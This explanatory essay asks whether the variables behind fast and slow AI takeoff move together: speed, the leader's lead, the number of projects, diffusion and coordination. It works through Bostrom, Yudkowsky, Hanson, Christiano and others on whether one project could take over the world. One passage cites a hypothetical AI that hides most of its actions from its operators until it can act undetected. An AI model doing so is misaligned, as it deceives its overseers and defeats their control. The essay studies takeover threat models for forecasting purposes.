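# Fast and slow AI takeoff: which variables distinguish the scenarios, and whether they move together

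## What AI takeoff is and which variables are in dispute

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, describes it more loosely as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, which forecasters discuss under the name "timelines". Someone can expect human-level AI to arrive only in 2060 and still expect it to far surpass humans within a week.

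People usually argue about whether AI takeoff will be fast or slow, but each term tends to imply more than speed. In the fast scenario, one project builds a system that improves itself over a few days, before anyone else has time to copy it or object. In the slow scenario, AI improves year by year, many companies sell similar products, and governments have a chance to write rules. Each scenario combines assumptions about several variables: the pace of progress, the size of the leader's lead, the number of serious competitors, how easily advances spread, and whether anyone agrees to hold back. These variables might move together, or they might vary separately, in which case the two scenarios are only two of the possible combinations.

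### How to measure speed

The best-known measure of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is the time between a machine of roughly human-level intelligence and one far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, lists his three categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom cared about these durations because they affect what people can do during a takeoff. If it lasts decades, institutions have time to react, and developers can test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. If it lasts only a few hours, people have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand.

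Other writers put the boundaries elsewhere. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days and a slow one years or decades, so an eight-month takeoff is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale and "fast" on theirs. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, measures takeoff from an AI that can replace an AI developer's entire coding staff to one that, on virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. One of the group's forecasters gave a 30% chance that this takes under a year and a 60% chance that it takes under three. He called the under-one-year case fast, though most of it would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale.

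A test that needs no measure of intelligence at all comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looks at world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. Takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes with no such four-year doubling before it. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, where an economy growing at 3% takes more than 23 years to double, so "slow" here is already wildly quick by any modern standard. (There is also the possibility that output never doubles in a single year, which Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing definitions, labels "no takeoff".)

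To see how unusual a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be, AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for times when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years having never before doubled within 4,000, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Estimates for these periods are rough. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the condition, so it was a slow takeoff by this definition.

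Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view, rejects economic growth as a measure of takeoff. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he expects world growth to stay near 5% a year until a sufficiently capable AI kills everyone, because regulation and inertia would keep weaker systems from affecting the figures. If he is right, AI capability could take off without faster economic growth, and output statistics would not show the takeoff until it was over.

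Takeoff speed can also be measured relative to people's ability to respond. Kovarik's *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) argues that calendar time is a proxy for how much useful work humanity can do on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the first human-level AIs were faithful simulations of people who share humanity's aims, they could do a great deal of careful work in a few days, and the takeoff might stay under control even if it looked explosive in calendar time. Kovarik half-seriously suggests counting the safety papers published in the interval. One reader objected that nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and that human capacity jumps in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War, so the measure has no scale. In the discussion under Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster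 takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant wanted a more political measure. They would time the period between senior officials realizing what is coming and AIs first becoming able to take over the world, because governments would do most of what they are going to do in that window.

Relative measures of takeoff speed are closer to what people care about, but they include the quality of human institutions in the definition of speed. This makes it harder to study whether speed and institutional quality are connected. Calendar time is a cruder measure, but it keeps speed separate from institutional quality.

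### Continuous and fast

Takeoff speed is distinct from continuity, which is whether capabilities follow their earlier trend or jump well above it. Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it equals. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates speed from continuity but notes that people use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably.

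An AI takeoff can be continuous and still fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Alexander was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose forecast doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities. Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

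For example, suppose human workers produce 100 units a year, while AI output of the same kind starts near zero and grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 100.01 | |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

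The AI column follows its trend throughout, so anyone who had plotted it could have predicted the next point. But the first one-year doubling of the total begins about five weeks into the fourth year, when AI output reaches 12.5 units and the whole economy has grown by only an eighth since the start. No four-year doubling comes before it, so this takeoff is "fast" by Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* concludes that progress can be gradual in technical terms and abrupt in economic ones.

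In a reply to that post, one reader worked through the case where AI output triples each year instead. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to three times human output. Over the preceding four years, AI's rise from almost nothing to parity, plus ordinary human growth, has already more than doubled the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow. The border between slow and fast takeoff in this toy economy is therefore at roughly a tripling a year, and output grows smoothly on both sides of it.

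Raemon weakly suspects that smooth takeoffs may be shorter on average than discontinuous ones. If AI improves steadily, developers can use each generation to help build the next, whereas a sudden breakthrough implies that AI contributed little to AI research until late. A takeoff could also be both slow and discontinuous, with decades of modest progress and an occasional surprise.

### The other variables

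The fast and slow takeoff scenarios each combine assumptions about five variables, one of which is speed. Another is the size of the leading project's lead, which has two measures that behave differently. The capability gap is how much better the leading project's AI is than the next project's at a given moment. The time lead is how long the next project needs to reach the leader's current level.

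An AI developer's lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the capability gap can grow while the time lead stays the same. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once made an argument that conflated the two measures, and withdrew it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He illustrates the difference there with two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing while the delay stays at three seconds. Published figures on AI sometimes give both measures. Since January 2026, the research group Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models on its aggregate capability index. An earlier Epoch AI comparison gave three months and about 7 points. If the best closed models began improving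 twice as fast while the open models stayed four months behind, the gap would double to 16 points. If the gap stayed at 8 points instead, the lag would fall to two months.

The size of the lead also depends on who counts as the follower. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The gap between the leading American companies is much smaller. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores, OpenAI's best model scored less than three points above Google's, and the error ranges overlapped.

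Another variable is the number of projects, where a project is any company, government programme or alliance that develops frontier AI as one unit. People usually want to know how power is divided among them. A takeoff is unipolar if one project ends up holding the power over advanced AI, and multipolar if several comparable projects share it. The number of projects is not enough to tell which, because one project out of twenty can be far ahead of the rest.

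"Diffusion" covers two largely separate processes. Transfer is the spread of advances from one developer to another, through publication, copying, staff who change jobs, leaks or theft. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes easy transfer as one lab making a big algorithmic breakthrough and another catching up shortly after. Adoption is the spread of AI use through businesses, governments and the wider economy. Either can happen without the other. One company could sell its AI to the whole world while no rival manages to copy it, or every lab could know the same techniques while hospitals and courts refuse to use them. In its model of lasting economic dominance, RAND, the American research institute, scores rival blocs separately on the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their stock of machines and money.

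Coordination, the last of the five variables, means agreements or common rules by which projects or states limit, slow or share AI development. It is separate from the number of projects, because projects can race or keep to a common limit whether there are two of them or ten.

Much of the interest in these variables comes from their combined effect on whether anyone gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world if it chose to. Kokotajlo points out that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. The advantage depends on the holder's lead over everyone else at the time, not on a fixed level of technology. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

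### What it would mean for the variables to move together

Two variables co-vary if learning one changes the odds on the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and that unipolar and multipolar outcomes are equally likely. If the two variables are unrelated, learning that takeoff will be fast leaves her probability of a unipolar outcome at 50%. But if she gives 40% to fast and unipolar, 40% to slow and multipolar, and 10% to each mixed case, learning that takeoff will be fast raises that probability to 80%. If all five variables co-vary like this, evidence about any one of them is evidence about the rest, and "fast" and "slow" are useful names for two kinds of future. If they don't, showing that takeoff will be gradual doesn't tell us who will end up in charge.

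There are several ways such a pattern can arise, and they do not license the same conclusions.

Takeoff speed may affect another variable, the number of projects that remain competitive. CeSIA reasons that in a fast takeoff the first system to make rapid progress could outpace all others, while a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up. Bostrom's version of the argument depends on the usual delay between rival projects. If this reasoning is right, slowing takeoff should leave more projects able to compete.

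A third factor may instead drive both the length of takeoff and the breadth of adoption. A commenter on Raemon's post called the various properties of takeoff "quite correlated". By this reasoning, if AI can improve itself through better software alone, it may become very superhuman before the economy shows much effect. If it needs more and better hardware, AIs have to help expand the supply, which causes more delay and more economic impact. The need for hardware would then both lengthen takeoff and widen adoption. A forecaster could still infer one from the other, but a government that stretched out takeoff by decree would have no reason to expect wider adoption.

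The variables may be correlated only because their definitions overlap. Christiano's 2018 essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which it calls fast takeoff, with continuous acceleration across many actors. This contrast concerns continuity and the number of projects, and hardly involves duration. Kokotajlo likewise remarks that being distributed is "a big part of what it means to be soft", soft being a common synonym for slow. Christiano's economic test also requires wide adoption, because AI cannot double world output over four years unless a large part of the world is using it. Under these definitions, a finding that slow takeoffs involve wide adoption would follow from the definitions rather than from evidence about AI development.

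Finally, the variables may seem linked because people tend to pair them when they describe takeoff. Raemon's complaint about the word "slow" is partly that Christiano, who popularised it, happened to expect a takeoff that was both smoother and later, and readers took the pairing as part of the word's meaning. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, begins with an argument he kept hearing, in which people reject the old picture of a single AI exploding in a single project and taking over because they consider sudden jumps in technology unrealistic. That objection is about continuity, but they also treat it as evidence against a single winner. The economist Robin Hanson is a counterexample to such pairings. He argued for years against the single-project picture, but Barnett warns readers that he never expected slow growth. Hanson thought AI could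 have the world economy doubling in a matter of months, with many parties sharing in the growth.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same pair of variables, and which ones are true determines how a forecaster can use a finding. For example, the four-month lag of open models is a finding about transfer and the size of a lead. It is a reason to revise a forecast of takeoff speed only if a direct or shared cause connects those variables to takeoff speed.

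## The view that one fast project would leave the rest behind

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the fullest argument that takeoff speed determines most of the other variables. Bostrom argues that once AI does most of the work of improving itself, progress becomes so fast that the first project to reach that stage finishes before the second has properly begun, and nobody has time to negotiate. On this view, the large lead, the single winner and the lack of any agreement all follow from the speed. Each step needs its own premises, some of which look weaker now than they did then.

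### Why takeoff might be fast

Bostrom writes the pace of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom admits that the equation is only qualitative until someone says how to measure both quantities, but it separates the question of whether the effort will grow from the question of whether improvement will get harder.

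Bostrom thinks AI could be easy to improve around human level. A project might lack only one insight, and leap past human ability once it finds that insight. An AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. If the software ran on a single PC, a million dollars would buy enough hardware to scale it up by a factor of thousands. He calls an unused resource of this kind an overhang.

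The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. The crossover is the point at which it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in ability adds substantially to the effort that produces the next gain.

In Bostrom's example, outside effort is constant and the system's ability at first doubles every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as ability rises. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the outsiders', so total effort has doubled. The next doubling of ability takes 7.5 months, and the following three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. In symbols, with *I* for ability and *c* for outside effort, growth changes from d*I*/d*t* = *cI* to d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. Under the second equation, ability passes a thousand times its crossover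 level just before 18 months after the crossover and reaches infinity at 18 months, though physical limits would intervene first.

Much of that acceleration comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work, ability grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it offsets the AI's growing contribution, so ability grows by the same amount each month and there is no explosion. Bostrom offers his numbers only as an illustration, and he doesn't rule out a slow takeoff.

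Katja Grace breaks the argument into ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*. The fifth, which she picks out as the most controversial, is that fast progress before the crossover either becomes explosive by itself or means that the crossover is near. She uses Google to show how far off a crossover can be. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast. An AI developer whose models do its programming is closer to the crossover than that, though researchers disagree about how close.

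One reader of her post asked why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. This objection has held up well, since developers trained today's language models on much of the internet, using some of the most expensive hardware in the world. That used up a good part of the overhang Bostrom had in mind, and his case for speed now depends mainly on AI taking over the research.

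### From speed to a single winner

Bostrom next compares the length of takeoff with the usual delay between rival projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts many years, several projects can go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

To estimate the usual delay, he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

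| Technology | First to have it | Delay before the other followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

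The average lag is about 26 months, but no race was close to it. The 36-month figure for the fusion bomb depends on what counts as one. Bostrom's own table dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, nine months after the American test. The 36 months fit the first Soviet test of a two-stage design like the American one, in November 1955.

Bostrom concludes that delays of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But six races between the same two governments, all involving heavy engineering, are weak evidence about software. His closest comparison to software is public-key cryptography. Academics discovered two of its central methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had secretly known them since the early 1970s. The British lead lasted for years, though the academics didn't know they had competitors.

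One project can also win when two are in takeoff at the same time, depending on how progress is spread over the takeoff as well as how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover.

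His 18-month growth curve shows how much a small delay might matter. If two projects follow that curve one week apart, the follower's AI is less than 2% behind when the leader reaches the crossover. When the leader's AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, the follower's is only about a hundred times as capable as the leader's was then. With a four-month delay, it would be only six times as capable. But a follower one week behind still reaches the thousandfold level one week after the leader, so the leader has one week to turn its advantage into control.

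Bostrom accepts that transfer narrows such gaps, because followers can copy the leader, but he expects the effect to weaken once the lead is large. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far behind to benefit from the slipstream. The follower's staff may no longer understand the leader's advances, or its systems may be too primitive to use them. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. Rivals can get secrets from a human-run project by poaching or bribing its disgruntled employees, but they could not do this if an AI did the work. On this account, transfer depends partly on the size of the lead, and so indirectly on speed.

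Bostrom thinks a small team, or even a lone hacker, might build the winning AI if the missing piece is a simple idea and most earlier work is public. He distinguishes the size of the group that builds the AI from the size of the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but it answered to a government whose electorate made up roughly a tenth of the world's adults. A single winning project could therefore answer to very few people or to many.

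Christiano doubts that a small team could outcompete the rest of the world. In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to do so. By the same arithmetic, a project spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold rise. A reader replied that it might be enough to dominate a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armed forces. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He agrees with Bostrom that a very fast change, especially one that surprised most people, would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but he doubts the change would be that fast. Robin Hanson, reviewing Bostrom's book on Overcoming Bias, disputes the link between a fast change and one project's dominance. He argues that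 feedback gives a project little lead if it speeds up software outside the project as much as inside it.

Bostrom also argues that a faster takeoff would leave states less able to coordinate. In a takeoff lasting decades, they could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Over months or years, they could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. Over hours or days, they could do neither. Even before takeoff, a country that thinks it can win alone has a reason to stay out of a joint project.

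But governments can also reduce the number of projects, so one project might dominate even a slow takeoff. Bostrom expects states that see a takeoff coming to nationalize the most promising projects on their territory, and he notes that watching the few best-funded projects is much easier than preventing all AI work everywhere.

The atomic bomb is a precedent against assuming that these variables move together. The United States was the only country to have it for 49 months, which left time to coordinate, but no agreement followed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin, who expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted, rejected it. The United States also did not use its long lead to take over the world, though Bostrom replies that the caution that restrains human governments need not restrain an AI.

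### Yudkowsky's local explosion

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concludes that a lead compounds only when the improvements stay with whoever made them. Even if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country need not pull further ahead. China's economy, for example, was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already learned. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because the chimpanzee gene pool never received the improvements.

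He then sketches two extremes. In an extremely local takeoff, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their AIs are so different in design that one can't use another's improvements. The first AI to take off does so because of an algorithm that nobody else has. Its abilities rise sharply near the end, and a seven-day lead grows large enough for it to shut down or restrict its competitors. In an extremely global takeoff, many projects have AIs that freely trade improvements. Owners earn more by selling an innovation than by hoarding it, and laggards grow faster because they can buy what the leaders discovered.

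Yudkowsky concedes that the two scenarios differ "along many dimensions that could potentially fail to be correlated". He still leans towards the local one because he thinks a single variable, how much further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting its gains in itself, could outweigh the rest. If some simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the next project would almost certainly not find it in those five seconds, and the discoverer would gain far more by using it than by selling it. The number of projects and how much they had previously published would then hardly matter.

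Yudkowsky finds the five-second case implausible. It shows that sufficiently high returns would produce a single winner, but it is not evidence that real returns are that high. If returns are lower, secrecy and compatibility matter again. He says that Hanson's arguments, and the faster progress of chess programs once developers shared their code, made him take the global scenario more seriously. He also says the two outcomes might be close enough that policy could determine which one happens.

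Yudkowsky argues that one AI could outdo the rest of the world because people do science inefficiently. They spend years in school relearning what others know, and they pass on ideas slowly through speech. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things. He therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match civilization's effort on the relevant problems. This partly answers Christiano's 10,000-fold figure, because the project would have to beat the world's AI research rather than its whole economy. But it is a poor answer when other companies have AIs too, because their systems don't need schooling either, so human inefficiency gives the leader no advantage over its closest rival.

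In his later debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a close rival might still be nearly powerless. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but far less than 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could. If AI has such thresholds, a project with slightly worse technology could be far less capable. How long that gap lasts again depends on the time lead. A rival that crosses the same threshold an hour later is a problem for the leader unless the leader can do what it needs to within that hour.

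### When rivals start together

A toy calculation makes Bostrom's comparison of takeoff length with the delay between projects more exact. Suppose that after the leader's takeoff begins, rivals start their own independently and at random, one every four months on average. The chance that no rival starts during a leader's takeoff of *T* months is e^(−*T*/4), which is about 94% for a takeoff of one week and about 1% for one of 18 months. These results depend heavily on the assumed four-month average.

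| Length of takeoff | One rival a month | One every 4 months | One every 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 month | 37% | 78% | 96% |
| 6 months | 0.2% | 22% | 79% |
| 18 months | under 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

At the average delay in Bostrom's six races, even an 18-month takeoff has a 50% chance of finishing before another project begins its own. If rivals start about a month apart, another project will probably begin before a one-month takeoff is over. Takeoff length is therefore a poor guide to the number of contenders without an estimate of the delay between projects.

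The calculation assumes that rivals' start times are independent of one another and of the speed of takeoff. But a shared cause could lead several projects to start at about the same time. Suppose everyone has been waiting for computing power to become cheap enough, and the next rival then starts an average of three days after the leader. The leader's chance of completing a one-week takeoff alone falls from 94% to about 10%. A forecaster who thought this scenario and the one with an average gap of four months equally likely would put the chance at 52%. That is far from certain, but still much higher than the forecaster's figure for an 18-month takeoff, which would be below 1%.

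The shared cause may also be what makes takeoff fast. One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff is that there might be plenty of spare hardware when someone writes human-level software. If that hardware is cheap and on open sale, rivals with comparable software can use it too. His other route to a fast takeoff, a single missing insight, favors one project, because that project can keep the insight to itself. A forecaster who knows only that takeoff will be fast can't tell which situation applies, and so can't infer how many contenders there will be.

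However, projects that start at the same time may still finish years apart. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, describes teams in many countries who knew in advance that the technology could have tremendous implications and tried to develop it. The first American and Soviet bombs still came 49 months apart. A common cause removes most of the delay between projects only if it supplies the last thing they lack. If they still need money, factories or skilled people, some may take years longer than others.

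The leader's progress may also affect its rivals' timing. Bostrom observes that proof an invention is possible encourages others to attempt it, and that fear of falling behind makes them work harder. Rivals would have time to react this way in an 18-month takeoff, but in a one-week takeoff they would mostly have to be ready beforehand. This strengthens the connection between slow takeoff and many contenders, and unlike the effect of cheap computing power, it results directly from the speed of takeoff.

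OpenAI and Google nearly tied in Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores, which looks more like a group approaching the threshold together than like arrivals at random four-month intervals. But similar scores don't show that the companies would reach it in the same week, and in a very fast takeoff a week's lead might be enough for one project to leave the rest behind.

### One parameter behind the disagreements

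The idea that speed determines the rest still has defenders. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that this one parameter "underlies a huge range of disagreements". She measures it by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think they will change the physical world slowly. She argues that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Her views on extinction and on whether to slow AI down also depend on this speed.

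This is a plausible account of why people disagree, but Cotra's example also depends on the six-month lead. For that lead to equal two centuries of progress, technology would have to advance 400 years per calendar year. At that pace, a one-week lead would equal about eight years of progress, which is a serious military advantage but a much less certain route to control of the world. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress and a one-week lead about ten weeks. People who agreed on Cotra's number could still disagree about who would end up in charge because they expected different leads.

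In her fast scenario, AI improves itself through research alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months, before physical technology changes much. In her slow scenario, the feedback has to wait until machines can also do the physical work of producing AI, including its hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that if the feedback ran through chip technology, power would be shared among the owners of algorithms, chips and the semiconductor supply chain, in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. If it ran through the whole industrial base, power would be spread more widely still, and China and the Gulf states would be more likely to hold a large share. The need for factories would then contribute to both slow takeoff and widely spread power, much as the need for hardware may contribute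 to both slow takeoff and wide adoption.

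## The view that growth could be fast but shared

The need for chips and factories is one reason a takeoff might spread power widely. Robin Hanson thinks power would stay spread out even if growth came mostly from software. He doesn't expect any one project to outgrow everyone else, even if the world economy came to double every few weeks or months. Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that already makes heavy use of slightly weaker AI.

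Both views depend on the difference between growing fast and gaining a larger share of the world economy. If the world economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. A project that started with a thousandth of it and also doubled every month would still have a thousandth. To take over by growing, a project has to grow faster than the rest of the world, and Hanson doesn't see how one could.

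### Hanson's objection to a local explosion

Hanson rejects a scenario he calls a "local explosion". In this scenario, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that at first can usually be beaten by one person with ordinary tools, but within weeks is powerful enough to take over the world.

Hanson takes "intelligence" to mean only average ability across many mental tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining specialized modules that evolution refined over a very long time, while computers combine modules that programmers wrote. A machine that was much better than the world at innovating in general would probably need better versions of thousands of modules, and Hanson thinks this is far more innovation than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. He compares people who expect one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the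 year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and threatening the town with it.

Hanson also expects innovations to spread through trade, much as in Yudkowsky's global scenario. A team that keeps an improved module to itself stops rivals from building on it, but gives up income that would have helped pay for its next project. If the team sells access, outsiders share in the feedback from better software, so the team doesn't pull far ahead of them. Katja Grace adds that until Bostrom's crossover, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the leading system, because it is still doing most of the work of improving that system.

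Some of Hanson's confidence comes from his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in the early 1990s. In that time he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more, and good ideas mostly had to wait for cheaper hardware. He allows one exception, the emulation of a human brain on a computer. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the team that completed the last step might see a sudden gain.

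Today's language models don't fit the module picture well. A developer trains one large network, and its translation, programming and legal drafting all improve together. Hanson also wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thinks Hanson's position has probably become less relevant since 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. All this weakens Hanson's reason for thinking no team could improve everything at once. His point about feedback holds up better. When a developer rents out a general-purpose model, customers can also use it to write software, and some of them build AI. How much they catch up with the developer depends on whether they get its best model or an older one.

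### Christiano's weaker predecessors

In his 2018 essay, Christiano makes an argument that doesn't depend on modules. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. Christiano argues that the weaker AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The owner of the best system would then face companies and armies already using the next best. He rejects the idea that economic growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

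He supports this by arguing that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have made a fortune six months earlier by raising half as much and training an AI that could merely transform it. The same reasoning applies to military power. If the final AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less on an earlier AI that gave it a large military advantage, and used that advantage to seize the owner's assets.

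Christiano also applies the argument to self-improvement. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started then. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again three months later. If the intervals kept halving, the series would end about a year after the first doubling. Christiano's gradualism therefore allows an explosion that takes about a year, provided weaker AI has already had large effects.

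Christiano answers Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. An ability that nobody is trying to improve can jump as a side effect of other changes, but AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Similarly, he argues that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, succeeded suddenly because individual programmers had built the best earlier Go programs, and a large, well-funded lab could easily outdo them. He would not expect such an easy win in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research.

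Yudkowsky answers with examples beyond chimpanzees of a small gap in ability producing a large gap in results. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, implying that there isn't one. His more worrying example is an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, and so has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Customers will pay for an AI that programs nine-tenths as well as the best one, but they have no similar reason to pay for an AI that is nine-tenths as good at deceiving them. Christiano's case is therefore much stronger for abilities that people want to buy than for abilities that matter only in a takeover.

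The debate also produced a small test of whether competition reduces a company's lead. Yudkowsky asked how the chip designer Nvidia could sustain a markup that Christiano estimated at tenfold. Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much while it sold few chips, and that he expected rivals such as Google to reduce the markup. But Nvidia's profit margins rose over the next few years as spending on AI chips soared. One chip company is weak evidence about AI takeoff, but Nvidia's rivals had strong reasons to catch up and plenty of money to spend on it.

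### Where Hanson and Christiano differ

In the discussion of his essay, Christiano wrote that Hanson's account of intelligence, with its claims about messy systems with many parts, was irrelevant to his own conclusion. He said that he disagreed with many of those claims and that they distracted from the best part of the case. A single insight that made AI better at everything would contradict Hanson's view, but it would contradict Christiano's only if nobody had already built and used a somewhat worse version.

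Weaker AI could come first without giving the leader a serious rival, if one company built both last year's best AI and this year's and nobody else had anything close. Christiano therefore needs a further premise, either that competitors are close behind or that the company sells its AI widely. The prospect of huge profits is a reason to expect both. But customers who rent an AI can lose access to it, so they are in a weaker position than a rival who owns one.

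Hanson and Christiano also mean different things by sharing. Hanson means a market in which many parties buy and sell improvements. In his 2014 guest passage for Grace, Christiano agrees that a small group will usually sell or lease its technology, because technology is worth more when more people use it. But in a war, the owner might lose more by strengthening an enemy than it gained by selling. He expects coalitions to form and share technology among their members until at most a handful of competing factions remain. That outcome would be multipolar, but most of the world's companies and many of its countries might have little say in it.

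### How much a project would have to outgrow the world

Christiano's 10,000-fold figure is for a team with a billion-dollar budget. If that team became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce what $10 trillion buys at ordinary productivity. That is about an eighth of world output in 2014, which was around $80 trillion. Christiano called this share "a modest fraction". Matching the whole world's output would have taken an 80,000-fold rise in productivity.

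AI budgets have since grown much faster than the world economy. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, an eighth of which is $15 trillion. The budgets below are round numbers, not figures from any company's accounts.

| Yearly budget | Rise needed to reach an eighth of world output | The same rise in doublings | Rise needed to match world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 15,000-fold | 13.9 | 120,000-fold |
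| $10 billion | 1,500-fold | 10.6 | 12,000-fold |
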